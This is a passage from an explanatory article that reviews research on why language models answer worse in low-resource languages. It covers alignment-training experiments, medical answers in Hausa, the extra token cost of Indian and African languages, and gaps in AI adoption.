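INCLINE gave between a fifth and a third of the improvement that translation did. This suggests that the model's Swahili states already contain some of the necessary information, but in a form that later layers can't use well. INCLINE's single matrix can correct only errors that follow the same pattern in every sentence, such as all of a language's states being shifted the same way relative to English. It can't add the meaning of a word the model hasn't learned, so such words may account for the rest of the improvement from translation.

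But INCLINE could also be a weak tool. It changes the model's representation of only the last token, not of any earlier word. Five hundred sentence pairs are few for a matrix with millions of entries, and Wang and colleagues found that adding more pairs of the same kind reduced accuracy. The average translation score was 46.1 without INCLINE, 48.2 with the original pairs, and 50.9 with professionally translated sentences instead, though those sentences came from the same collection as the test.

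Better alignment may not be the reason for the improvement. For Chinese, the best α on the story test was negative, so the method subtracted the English-like state. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best value depends on how closely a language is related to English. But if moving states towards English helps because the model's knowledge is in English, moving them away from it should make performance worse.

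Some of the largest gains also seem to come from fixing a different problem. INCLINE raised Mistral 7B's score on the Swahili story test from 2.6% to 25.7%, but guessing would score 50%. The model probably hardly ever gave a usable answer without INCLINE, and did so more often with it. Llama 3.1 8B gained an average of 5.4 points over seven languages, but most of that came from Indonesian, where it had scored only 37.5% without INCLINE. Its Swahili score rose from 54.0% to 55.7%.

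### Supplying only the meanings of words

Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025) tested the second possibility more directly in *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs*. They gave small models a sentence in one of 20 poorly supported languages and asked which of seven topics it was about, such as sports or health. In one version, the prompt also included an English translation of each word, but not of the whole sentence. For our example, the prompt would include "pancreas" as the translation of *kongosho*.

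The table shows accuracy for some of the languages. A model that always chose the most common topic would score 25%.

| Language | DeepSeek 7B | With word translations | Llama 3.2 3B | With word translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dzongkha | 12.8% | 62.3% | 12.7% | 48.0% |
| Tigrinya | 18.6% | 36.8% | 16.7% | 37.3% |
| Tamasheq | 11.8% | 26.5% | 16.2% | 23.5% |
| Wolof | 38.7% | 50.5% | 44.1% | 34.3% |
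| Kazakh | 56.9% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 69.1% |

In Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, DeepSeek's accuracy went from very poor to fairly good, compared with 82.8% in English. When Li and colleagues removed the Dzongkha sentence and left only the English words in their original order, accuracy rose further, to 67.6%, so the Dzongkha text had not been helping. For this model and task, missing vocabulary is enough to explain most of the failure.

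The word translations came from NLLB, Meta's translation system, which performs poorly in some of these languages. Bad translations probably explain why Llama did worse in Wolof with the word translations than without them. I've left out the even larger gains that Li and colleagues report for N'Ko, Santali and one form of Minangkabau, because they made those word lists partly from the correct translations of the test sentences.

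Word translations didn't help Llama on reading comprehension, the only other task the researchers tried. A single word like *pancreas* can show that a sentence is about health. To answer a question about a passage, a model also needs information about who did what to whom, which a list of words doesn't provide. Better word translations might have helped, as the researchers suggest, but they would still leave out grammar and word order.

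They also showed the models one other sentence in the language with its English translation. This helped when the sentence resembled the one in the question, but a randomly chosen one often lowered accuracy. DeepSeek's accuracy in Santali rose from 17.2% to 45.6% with a similar sentence and fell to 14.7% with a random one. A similar sentence is likely to be about the same topic, so its English translation may have hinted at the answer. The models probably didn't learn much Santali from one sentence.

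These results suggest that several causes contribute, and that their mix depends on how much of a language the model has learned. Small models lack most Dzongkha vocabulary, so there is little for better alignment to improve. Llama 3.1 has learned nearly all the Italian words, so its errors are more likely to come from how it combines or uses them. Swahili probably lies between the two, at least for models with a few billion parameters. No one has run all of these interventions on the same model and questions, which would show how many errors each can correct.

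### Why writing contributed so little

The mathematics test, like multiple-choice tests, requires hardly any writing in Swahili, because the model reasons in English and then only has to give a number. The small share that Kang and colleagues attribute to writing therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the translation barrier.

The input languages also differed. The translation barrier was most prominent for words in Spanish, which the models read well, whereas Qwen3-4B often misread Swahili. A model tends to fail at reading the input or writing the output, whichever involves a language it handles poorly. When someone asks a question in Swahili and wants an explanation in Swahili, the model has to do both well, and translating the question into English fixes only the reading.

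## Training models to align languages better

If weak alignment causes errors, training a model to align Swahili better with English should improve its Swahili answers. This is the most direct test of the mediator account, and unlike the run-time repairs in the previous section, it changes the model itself. But the parallel sentences used in this training also give the model more Swahili text, which could itself improve the answers. A fair test therefore compares the model with a second one trained on the same sentences without the alignment objective. Some of the best-known results look much weaker in that comparison.

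### How a contrastive loss works

Most of these methods use a contrastive loss, a number that is low when a sentence is closer to its translation than to other sentences. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. For a Swahili sentence s and its English translation t, the loss is:

loss = −log [e^(cos(s, t)/τ) / Σ e^(cos(s, v)/τ)]

The sum covers every English sentence v in the batch, including the translation. The temperature, τ, controls how much small differences in cosine matter.

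This example compares "Kongosho hutengeneza insulini" ("The pancreas makes insulin") with three English sentences, using the same invented cosines as the earlier example. The model computes a state for each sentence, and the cosine between the Swahili sentence and its correct translation is 0.85. Dividing this by a temperature of 0.1 gives 8.5, and raising e to that power gives 4,915. The same steps give 6,634 for the sentence about the liver and 3,294 for the one about the heart. The translation's share of the total is 33%, so the loss is −log 0.33, or 1.11.

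| English sentence | Cosine before | Share before | Cosine after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pancreas makes insulin (translation) | 0.85 | 33% | 0.95 | 86% |
| The liver makes bile | 0.88 | 45% | 0.75 | 12% |
| The heart pumps blood | 0.81 | 22% | 0.60 | 3% |

If training moves the cosines to the "after" values, the loss falls to 0.15. The loss needs the two non-matching sentences because, if it only rewarded similarity between translations, the model could minimize it by giving every sentence the same state.

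This loss trains the model to do nearly the same thing that the retrieval test measures. Training should therefore raise the retrieval score, so a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has become more useful.

### Aligning the middle layers

Liu and Niehues found that better-aligned languages benefit more from training in other languages. They then applied a contrastive loss to the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, alternating it with training on an ordinary task. In the main experiment, they trained the models to pick out details from commands in five high-resource languages and tested them in 15 others. The alignment steps used sentence pairs between English and five of the 15 test languages (Welsh, Javanese, Japanese, Swahili and Tagalog).

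| | Llama 3, task only | Llama 3, with alignment | Qwen 2.5, task only | Qwen 2.5, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, five aligned languages | 51.7 | 55.5 | 41.6 | 46.5 |
| Task score, all 15 new languages | 60.2 | 61.7 | 53.5 | 55.3 |
| Translations retrieved | 39.4% | 73.2% | 20.9% | 20.5% |

The task scores are F1 scores. Nearly all the improvement was in the five aligned languages, and the other ten gained 0.4 points on average.

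The task-only models did not see the extra sentence pairs, so this experiment does not control for the effect of extra text. But there were only a few hundred pairs for the lower-resource languages, too few to teach a model much Welsh, for example, so extra text is a less likely explanation for the results here than in most such studies.

Qwen's improvement at the task is harder to explain because its retrieval score didn't improve. Liu and Niehues point out that this score started at zero in many low-resource languages. Qwen's alignment might have improved without raising the score, but the measured alignment can't explain the gain.

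A second experiment, on translation, had the opposite result. Both versions of each model trained on the same sentences, so the control was sound. Qwen's retrieval score rose from 38.8% to 75.6%, although some of the test sentences had also been in the training data. Its score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, did not change for new languages and fell by 0.8 points for the languages in the training data. Llama's COMET score rose by 1.1 points when translating from English into new languages and by 0.2 in the other direction.

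Applying the loss at Llama's last layer improved retrieval mainly in that layer, yet the task score in new languages was 62.0, about the same as with the loss in the middle. The gains may therefore not depend on a better shared representation in the middle layers. With the loss at layer 8 of 32, the score was 58.0, lower than without any alignment training, possibly because early layers mainly process basic features of the text, as Liu and Niehues suggest.

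### Alignment training and extra text

Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used much more parallel text in *AlignX*. They trained five models on about 900,000 translation examples with three objectives: next-token prediction, a contrastive loss at an intermediate layer, and classifying whether two sentences are in the same language, at the last layer. They then trained the models to follow instructions in ten languages, including Arabic, Greek, Hindi and Vietnamese.

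Their main translation result is an improvement of 0.43 to 4.76 points over the original models on BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100 by counting word sequences they share with a reference translation. But they also trained a control on the same data in the same two stages, without the contrastive loss or the classifier:

| Model | Original | Same text, no alignment | AlignX | Added by alignment |
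|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 8.16 | 11.93 | 12.29 | +0.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.44 | 14.11 | 14.04 | −0.07 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4.86 | 8.47 | 8.63 | +0.16 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 7.76 | 11.55 | 12.52 | +0.97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.32 | 20.94 | 20.75 | −0.19 |

On average, the models gained 3.1 points, about 0.25 from the alignment objectives and the rest from the text. LLaMA 2 benefited most clearly. Its scores for translation into Arabic, Greek and Hindi were about 1.5 points higher than the control's, but still only 4 or 5. On a translated test of common misconceptions, the difference from the control ranged from −0.1 to +1.7 points.

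Parallel text might improve alignment without any special loss. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *From Unaligned to Aligned*, collected TED talk transcripts in 113 languages, with up to 50 versions of the same sentence. They continued the training of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on 5 million tokens of this text, and trained controls on 5 million tokens of unrelated text in many languages. These are Qwen's results on exam questions, with retrieval as the measure of alignment:

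| | Original | Unrelated text | Parallel text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 35.2% | 35.6% | 36.6% |
| High-resource languages | 49.6% | 51.3% | 55.8% |
| Translations retrieved | 12% | 14% | 19% |

Training on parallel text improved both alignment and accuracy. But the control text came from a different collection, so it differed in quality and subject matter. The carefully translated talks may have been better training material for those reasons.

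High-resource languages also gained more from the training than low-resource ones, which widened the gap between them from 14.3 to 19.2 points. Under the mediator account, weak alignment mainly holds back low-resource languages, so they should have gained the most, unless the training improved their alignment less. Shen and colleagues' alignment scores are averages over 32 languages, so they don't show whether this happened. Llama showed the same pattern, but its scores in low-resource languages were below the 25% expected from guessing, so the training may have taught it to give usable answers.

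In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues trained the instruction-following version of Qwen on exercises made from the transcripts. Translation exercises raised its exam score in low-resource languages from 63.6% to 68.5%. Exercises in rating how similar sentences in different languages are, which sound closer to alignment training, lowered the score from 63.6% to 61.3%.

Two studies added parallel text at the start of training instead of to a finished model. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained models with different proportions of translated sentences. The translations may have helped languages share representations sooner in early training and reduced the number of language-specific neurons, but models trained without translations reached similar levels of alignment.

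*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) compared training models on each document next to its translation with training on the two separately. Placing them together helped the models share information across languages but did not consistently improve their general language understanding. The researchers suggest that training on pairs of languages is a poor match for tests in a single language. However, a two-stage approach consistently beat standard training on the same number of tokens, so the benefit of parallel text may depend on when and how it is used in training.

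### Aligning the reasoning

The most encouraging result with a proper control comes from He and colleagues, whose method, SOLAR, aligns what the model is about to write. Instead of a single next token, SOLAR takes the 30 most likely ones and averages their vectors, weighted by probability. The result is called a soft token:

soft token = Σ p(v) × E(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v and E(v) is its vector. Suppose the model gives *blood* a probability of 80% and *damu* 20% when reasoning in English, and *blood* 30% and *damu* 70% when reasoning in Swahili. The chosen words are different, but the soft tokens can be quite similar because both are mixtures of the same two vectors.

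SOLAR averages the soft tokens over the whole response in each language and adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × [1 − cos(English average, Swahili average)]

The method treats the English average as fixed, so the penalty moves only the Swahili one. He and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and trained on 1,000 difficult questions with worked solutions, which a Gemini model had translated into several languages. The control trained on the same solutions without the penalty. They tested the models in seven languages on mathematics and science questions:

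| | Original | Same text, no alignment | SOLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average of four tests | 38.9% | 45.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics in Swahili | 29.0% | 47.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, average of four tests | 63.3% | 68.7% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics in Swahili | 59.4% | 79.8% | 81.4% |

Alignment helped in both models, but the text helped more. In Swahili, the text alone accounted for about three quarters of the smaller model's improvement and over 90% of the larger model's. Even after SOLAR, the smaller model scored far below the 88.0% it reached on a similar test when Kang and colleagues put an English version of each question into its reasoning.

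He and colleagues also tried two earlier methods on the same data. Compared with the control, Liu and Niehues's method raised the average by 0.6 points in the smaller model and 0.4 in the larger one. AlignX raised it by 0.5 and 0.1 points respectively. On Swahili mathematics, AlignX matched SOLAR in the smaller model but was level with the control in the larger one.

English was the best language to align with. When the researchers aligned the other languages with English's alternatives, the smaller model's Swahili score was 40.6% with Chinese and 36.8% with French, compared with 47.2% without any alignment penalty. This supports one part of the mediator account, that Swahili benefits from alignment with English because the model can do more in English. Alignment with a language the model handles less well may reduce performance.

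The comparison with the control may also slightly understate the support for the mediator account. In the smaller model's last layer, the average cosine between translations was 0.14 originally, 0.30 after ordinary training and 0.50 after SOLAR. Ordinary training therefore improved alignment too, which may explain some of its benefit. Comparing SOLAR with a control trained on the same text measures only the effect of the additional alignment. However, the confounder account also predicts that more text will improve both alignment and accuracy.

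SOLAR's gains don't show that the model reads Swahili questions better, either. The penalty applies only to the response, so the model may instead have become better at reasoning or expressing itself in Swahili.

Another recent method aligns languages through the routers in "mixture of experts" models. Routers select which parts of a layer process each token. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) tests the method on four models and seven languages and presents the results as causal evidence that alignment improves performance. The results are causal evidence that the training method improves performance, but attributing the improvement to alignment would also require ruling out the training's other effects.

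### The costs of too much alignment

Weighting alignment too heavily in training can make a model worse. On school mathematics, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.0% across the seven languages before training and 78.3% after training with SOLAR. When He and colleagues doubled the weight of the alignment penalty, the average fell to 69.3%, lower than before training. They suggest that the penalty had overwhelmed the ordinary training objective.

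AlignX includes a language classifier to address a similar problem. When Bu and colleagues removed the classifier from a version of LLaMA 7B trained on five European languages, the share of translations in the wrong language rose from 4.2% to 12.6%. This supports Hämmerl and colleagues' warning that a model needs some of the differences between languages.

Alignment can also make answers less suited to the places where a language is spoken. For example, someone who asks in Swahili for the emergency number probably doesn't want the American one. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) found that existing alignment methods consistently improved the transfer of general knowledge but made answers less culturally appropriate. The researchers recovered part of the loss by adjusting hidden states at particular layers while the model ran, so the training had suppressed some of the local knowledge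 without erasing it. A benchmark translated from English would measure the improvement in general knowledge but miss the loss of cultural appropriateness.

### Better alignment without better performance

The main contrary result comes from *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze worked with XLM-R, an encoder with 270 million parameters. They aligned it on four language pairs: German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh and Korean–Kazakh. For each pair, they used 80,000 to 100,000 parallel sentences and three possible losses:

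- a contrastive loss for whole sentences
- a contrastive loss for tokens
- XLM-R's original objective, which is to predict hidden words

They tried all seven combinations, which gave 28 models. They then trained each model on English examples of two tasks, sorting sentences by topic and labelling parts of speech, and tested it in nine other languages.

When they trained the whole model on the English examples, the alignment step changed average accuracy by at most 4 points in either direction, from 88% for topics and 72% for parts of speech. The effects were much larger when they trained only a final classification layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows the change in topic accuracy, in percentage points, from the 72% reached without alignment training.

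| Loss | German–English | English–Kazakh | Japanese–Kazakh | Korean–Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction only | +1 | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| Sentence alignment only | +15 | +10 | +11 | +13 |
| Token alignment only | −9 | −20 | −6 | −18 |
| All three | +13 | +10 | +12 | +11 |

The models with large drops in performance were trained with the token loss alone, which also made them much worse at matching translations. For Kazakh and English, the share of sentences whose translation was among the five closest candidates fell by 67 percentage points. Alignment by this measure and performance fell together, as the mediator account predicts.

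Training on word prediction with the same sentences, which controls for the effect of extra text, barely improved topic accuracy. Sentence alignment itself therefore raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points when only the last layer was trained on the task. But training the whole unaligned model on English examples brought it to 88%, slightly above the 87% of the best aligned model with only its last layer trained. Alignment seems to have given the model something useful that it could also learn from the task itself.

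The result was the opposite for part-of-speech tagging. When only the last layer was trained, word prediction raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points and sentence alignment raised it by 1 to 4 points, but combining all three losses lowered it by 1 to 4 points.

Veitsman and colleagues explain the difference with gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters affects the loss most. If the gradients for alignment and for a task have a high cosine similarity, a small training step that improves alignment also improves performance on the task. If the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles), the step has almost no effect on task performance, and if their cosine similarity is negative, the step reduces task performance.

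For parts of speech, all but one of the 28 cosines were between −0.10 and 0.10. For topics, they were between −0.05 and 0.18, and the sentence loss alone gave 0.12 to 0.18. At a cosine of 0.12, a small step towards better alignment yields about 12% of the improvement from an equally long step aimed directly at the task.

This explanation is plausible, but "nearly orthogonal" understates the relationship. Two random directions in a space with 270 million dimensions typically have a cosine of less than 0.001, so 0.12 is a substantial overlap. Over thousands of steps, this overlap could well produce the gains in topic accuracy.

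The study also had limited room to raise alignment. German and English were already so well aligned that retrieval couldn't improve, and even for Kazakh and English, the sentence loss raised retrieval by only 6 points. Such a small change in alignment may not be enough to affect a fully trained classifier.

XLM-R is also quite different from a current chatbot. It is a small encoder that doesn't write answers, and labelling a word as a noun doesn't require a fact the model learned in another language. The experiment does show that a higher alignment score doesn't guarantee better performance on every task. The version with the fixed model may be the closer comparison for a chatbot that answers without training on the task, because the later layers have to use the states as they are. Sentence alignment also helped most in that version.

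### Crowded states within one language

A model's representation of a language can also be defective in itself, whether or not it is aligned with English. In Swahili, for example, the crowding described in the first section might put the states for *moyo* (heart), *ini* (liver) and *kongosho* (pancreas) so close together that the model can hardly distinguish them.

Meyer and Buys looked for crowding in 30 languages and nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each language, they measured the average cosine similarity between the states of randomly chosen tokens and how evenly the states use the available dimensions. In the last layer of every model, languages with less text tended to have more crowded states that used the dimensions less evenly. The rank correlation between the amount of text and the average cosine similarity was −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B,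 which handles more languages well. Amharic didn't fit the pattern, probably because of its script.

Meyer and Buys then tested whether crowding causes poor performance. They continued training all nine models separately on each of ten African languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Zulu and Oromo. In one version, they added the average cosine between token states in the last layer to the loss, so that training would spread the states out. The control used the same text without this penalty.

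The penalty worked as intended. In Qwen3 8B, the average cosine fell by 0.69, compared with 0.004 in the control. But it made almost no difference to the average score on *IrokoBench*'s tests of knowledge, inference and mathematics:

| Model | Original | More text | More text, states spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.5% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.0% | 25.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1% | 25.0% | 25.1% |
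| Gemma 3 4B | 24.2% | 25.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.0% | 36.3% | 36.4% |

Across all nine models, the penalty changed the average by −0.2 to +0.4 points. A second penalty, which spread the states more evenly across the dimensions, did no better. Meyer and Buys call the gains marginal and report somewhat larger ones on mathematics. For example, Gemma 3 12B rose from 15.6% to 16.5% when the prompt contained no solved examples.

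Many of the models scored close to chance on the multiple-choice tests, which would hide small improvements. The penalty also affected only the last layer, so it could not have helped the models read a question or find a fact in earlier layers. Still, the result fits the confounder account of crowding, since spreading out the states did little to correct the answers. More text raised the scores of several of the larger models by 2 to 3 points, with or without the penalty.

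## What the gap means for speakers of under-served languages

Alignment training has closed only part of the gap so far. People who use one of the strongest models in Swahili or Yoruba now lose little accuracy, but many people use smaller models or speak languages with far less text. The answers they get are less reliable and often cost more to produce, and both problems may discourage them from using AI at all.

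### Health, schooling and public services

Tens of millions of people in northern Nigeria and the Sahel speak Hausa. For *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues wrote 12 medical questions in English and Hausa about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. In one, a tuberculosis patient feels well after two months and asks whether to stop treatment. The answer is no, because the standard course lasts six months and stopping early is a major cause of drug resistance.

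Two fluent Hausa speakers graded answers from six models against Nigerian treatment guidelines. Five of the models had 4 to 9 billion parameters and can run offline on ordinary computers. The sixth was one of Google's much larger Gemini models. A correct answer scored 2, a partially correct one 1, a wrong or unintelligible one 0 and a harmful one −1. The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while Gemini averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa.

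MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, gave no output for most Hausa questions. Llama 3.1 8B often answered them in Swahili, an unrelated language. Other small models gave fluent, confident and wrong advice, which is more dangerous because patients can't easily tell it's wrong. The graders judged 5% of the small models' English answers and 38% of their Hausa answers harmful. The Hausa figure fell to 25% after the graders settled a disagreement about whether unintelligible replies count as harmful.

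Oladimeji and colleagues conclude that the problem is small models, not Hausa. But the small models did well in English, so the problem is the combination of a small model and a language it has barely learned. The comparison with Gemini is also weak, because service errors removed many of Gemini's answers and the published averages imply that its score comes from the four tuberculosis questions alone.

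The test can't show whether weak alignment caused the errors. The researchers point out that the Swahili answers suggest a different problem: some models may not distinguish African languages from one another well enough. Closer alignment wouldn't obviously fix that.

For public services, the closest evidence is the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test of voting questions, in which Spanish answers more often left out something a voter needed. In education, bad answers may do the most damage in poor countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) classified 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024. Schoolwork was the main use for most users in two thirds of countries, and it was more common in poorer countries (rank correlation with income −0.64). The study did not check whether the answers were right.

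*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that safety training also carries over less reliably to the African languages Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

### The price of extra tokens

Companies that build products on a commercial model usually pay for every token it reads and writes. If a language needs more tokens for the same content, the bill rises in proportion:

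monthly cost = chats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × r

The token counts here are for English, and r is the number of tokens the other language needs for each English token.

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measures r for 25 combinations of Indian language and script, using 2,009 professionally translated sentences. It also estimates the cost of a customer support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month, each with 800 input and 400 output tokens in English. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o. Each English chat would cost $0.002 for input and $0.004 for output, for a total of $600 (56,640 rupees) a month. In Odia, the main language of the state of Odisha, r is 5.01, so the same service would cost about $3,000 a month.

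The table compares GPT-4o with Sarvam 105B, a model that the company Sarvam AI built for Indian languages.

| Language | r, GPT-4o | Monthly cost, GPT-4o | r, Sarvam 105B | Monthly cost, Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | ₹56,640 | 1.00 | ₹3,600 |
| Hindi | 1.57 | ₹89,145 | 1.31 | ₹4,700 |
| Marathi | 1.82 | ₹102,829 | 1.39 | ₹5,000 |
| Odia | 5.01 | ₹283,601 | 1.43 | ₹5,100 |

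GPT-5 has the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, so its ratios are the same. The worst case was Santali in its own script, with an r of 13.7 for GPT-4o and 1.81 for Sarvam 105B. The choice of model can affect cost more than the language does, since the Odia bot on Sarvam would cost less than a tenth as much as the English bot on GPT-4o. But Arimbur and colleagues did not compare answer quality.

The size of the chats is an assumption, and real customers write less formally than the test sentences. Many bots process a fixed set of English instructions before each chat, which costs the same whatever language the customer uses. With 1,000 tokens of such instructions, the Odia bot on GPT-4o would cost 3.8 times as much as the English one instead of 5 times.

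Extra tokens also use up the context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) estimates the usable window by dividing its nominal size by the token ratio. By this estimate, a 128,000-token window holds about as much content in Odia as 25,500 tokens hold in English. A long manual that a bot needs to consult might not fit. Replies also take longer, because a model writes one token at a time.

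Somide estimated similar penalties for African languages. With GPT-5's tokenizer, Yoruba needs 1.85 times as many tokens per word as English, Amharic 7.4 times and Bambara in the N'Ko script 8.9 times. These ratios probably overstate the extra cost for languages such as Amharic and Zulu, which pack more content into each word. Exchange rates can raise the cost further, because most providers charge in dollars. Between January 2024 and June 2026, the dollar rose from 900 to 1,360 Nigerian naira, so the same charge in dollars became 51% more expensive in naira.

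Users of free chatbots don't pay this cost directly, but a company might decide it can't afford to offer its service in Odia, or might switch to a cheaper model that answers less accurately.

### Who uses AI, and in which language

Microsoft estimates how many people use AI from data its own products collect, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported second-quarter shares of 28.8% and 16.2% in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap was by then 12.6 percentage points, up from 9.8 in early 2025.

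These comparisons don't control for income or internet access, so they can't show how much language matters. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of language from these other factors. They sorted 147 countries by how much text exists in each country's main language. In 2025, 9.9% of people used AI in countries with a low-resource main language, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. When they controlled for GDP per capita, internet access, electricity and the age of the population, the gap shrank to 2.1 percentage points.

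If the model is right, language therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the raw 11.4-point gap. Four methods gave estimates between 1.7 and 2.3 points, but even this smaller effect is uncertain because two of the four margins of error include zero.

The classification of countries is also crude. Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource, presumably because French is an official language there, although many people mainly speak other languages. That probably makes the effect of language look smaller than it is. But the researchers did not control for literacy or schooling, which may be lower in the countries with low-resource languages. If so, the effect would look larger than it is.

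The World Bank's 2026 Atlas of Global Development controls for internet access more simply, by counting visits per internet user. In its chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report that in May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. The comparison is between income groups, so it doesn't hold income constant. They list language among the barriers but don't estimate its effect. Some of the other barriers are severe, such as the price of mobile data in low-income countries, where five gigabytes cost more than 15% of an average person's total budget.

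Microsoft reports that AI use in South Korea rose from 30.7% to 37.1% of working-age people between late 2025 and early 2026, and it attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle local languages better. That is plausible, but use in the United Arab Emirates rose almost as much over the same period, from 64.0% to 70.1%, and Microsoft doesn't attribute that rise to language. Without a control group, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of better Korean-language models from that of other changes.

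Adoption figures also don't show which language people use. Daepp and Slaughter compared the share of Copilot users in each country who mostly wrote in English with the share of the population that knows English. In Asia and Africa, English was more common among Copilot users than in the population, while in Europe and the Americas the reverse was usually true. African languages hardly appeared. Use of a language stayed rare until models scored about 65% on an exam translated into it, and models averaged 41% in the African languages.

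This pattern has more than one explanation. People may switch to English because a chatbot handles their own language badly, or early users may be the people who already know English well. Models in 2024 were also much worse in African languages than current models are. Daepp and Slaughter caution against concluding that people should learn English to use AI, because that would make users responsible for a problem developers can fix.

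### Three standards of fairness

People who call for fair treatment of languages may have different goals in mind:

- **Equal accuracy:** a model answers the same questions equally well in every language.
- **Equal cost:** the same content costs the same, takes the same time and uses the same share of the context window.
- **Adequacy:** a model knows about the things that speakers of a language ask about, and understands and uses words as they do.

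A model can do well on one standard and badly on the others. In *Global PIQA*, the best model was nearly as accurate in Lingala as in English on the translated questions, but every model did much worse on the questions that Lingala speakers wrote. Lingala also needs about 1.5 times as many tokens per word as English with GPT-5's tokenizer, so using the model in Lingala probably costs more too. A developer who published only the score on the translated questions would make it seem that Lingala speakers get nearly the same service as English speakers.

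The standards can even conflict when adequacy requires different answers in different languages, since equal accuracy, as benchmarks measure it, requires the same one. Because treatment advice from elsewhere might not apply in Nigeria, Oladimeji and colleagues graded answers by Nigerian guidelines, which prohibit chloroquine for falciparum malaria. Testing for adequacy is also difficult, even for people who know the region. One of the study's Hausa questions used *agbo*, a Yoruba word for a traditional remedy, and the answers suggest that it confused the models.

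### English as the reference language

Aligning other languages more closely with English would mainly serve the first standard. The best argument for doing so is that most of the world's written knowledge is unavailable in most languages. Philippy, Guo and colleagues note in *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) that Oromo, Sindhi, Sundanese, Igbo and Yoruba each have 50 to 100 times as many speakers as Luxembourgish but fewer Wikipedia articles. Nobody is likely to write a medical library in Oromo soon. If a model can connect an Oromo question to what it learned from English textbooks, a patient can get an answer that isn't available in existing Oromo text.

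The argument against aligning other languages with English is that English becomes the standard for what words mean and which answers are right. Ravisankar and colleagues, for example, use the English hidden states as the reference in their experiments. If a Swahili-speaking patient says that her *mkono* (hand or arm) hurts and a model represents this exactly like "my hand hurts", its alignment score may improve, but it no longer represents the possibility that she means her arm. The loss can be larger for customs and institutions, where *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* found that alignment training made answers less appropriate.

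The risk from alignment with English depends on the question. Alignment is unlikely to distort facts that are true everywhere, such as that the pancreas makes insulin. But for questions about inheritance, marriage or land rights, an answer drawn from English may describe another country's law.

English is a better reference language only because models have learned more in it, which is probably why Chinese and French worked less well in He and colleagues' experiments. If a model were as capable in Swahili as in English, developers would have little reason to prefer English.

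### Why transfer was not enough for Luxembourgish

Philippy and colleagues report that large commercial models are noticeably less fluent in Luxembourgish than in neighbouring languages and often confuse it with German. Luxembourgish has only about 400,000 speakers, but it should be an easy case for cross-lingual transfer because it is closely related to German, has borrowed many French words and uses the Latin alphabet. It is also the national language of a rich country that pays for dictionaries and spelling rules.

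Part of the trouble lies in the parallel sentences that alignment training needs. Philippy and colleagues checked four public collections of English–Luxembourgish pairs and counted how many of the supposedly Luxembourgish sentences were in some other language:

| Collection | Not Luxembourgish |
|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | 0.8% |
| NLLB | 21.4% |
| KDE4 | 70.1% |
| CCMatrix | 99.4% |

A developer who used the last collection would mostly align English with languages other than Luxembourgish. Members of the same group had to build a better collection from a local news provider's articles. They first matched articles on the same subject published within three days of each other, then matched individual sentences. Automatic tools had failed because the provider publishes each language on a different website and often changes the content for different readers.

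Models given a few solved examples did better when the instructions were in English, French or German and the answers in Luxembourgish than when everything was in Luxembourgish. Training models on a Luxembourgish dictionary of synonyms and translations worked better for sorting texts by topic than the usual method of training them to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Philippy and colleagues conclude that transfer and language-specific work depend on each other. They suggest that Luxembourgish shows roughly the most that transfer can achieve for a low-resource language, though they call this a theoretical approximation. If transfer falls short in Luxembourgish, it will probably do worse in Oromo, which is more distant from English and has less funding.

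### Who can fix which problem

The right remedy depends on why a model fails, and so does the choice of who should provide it:

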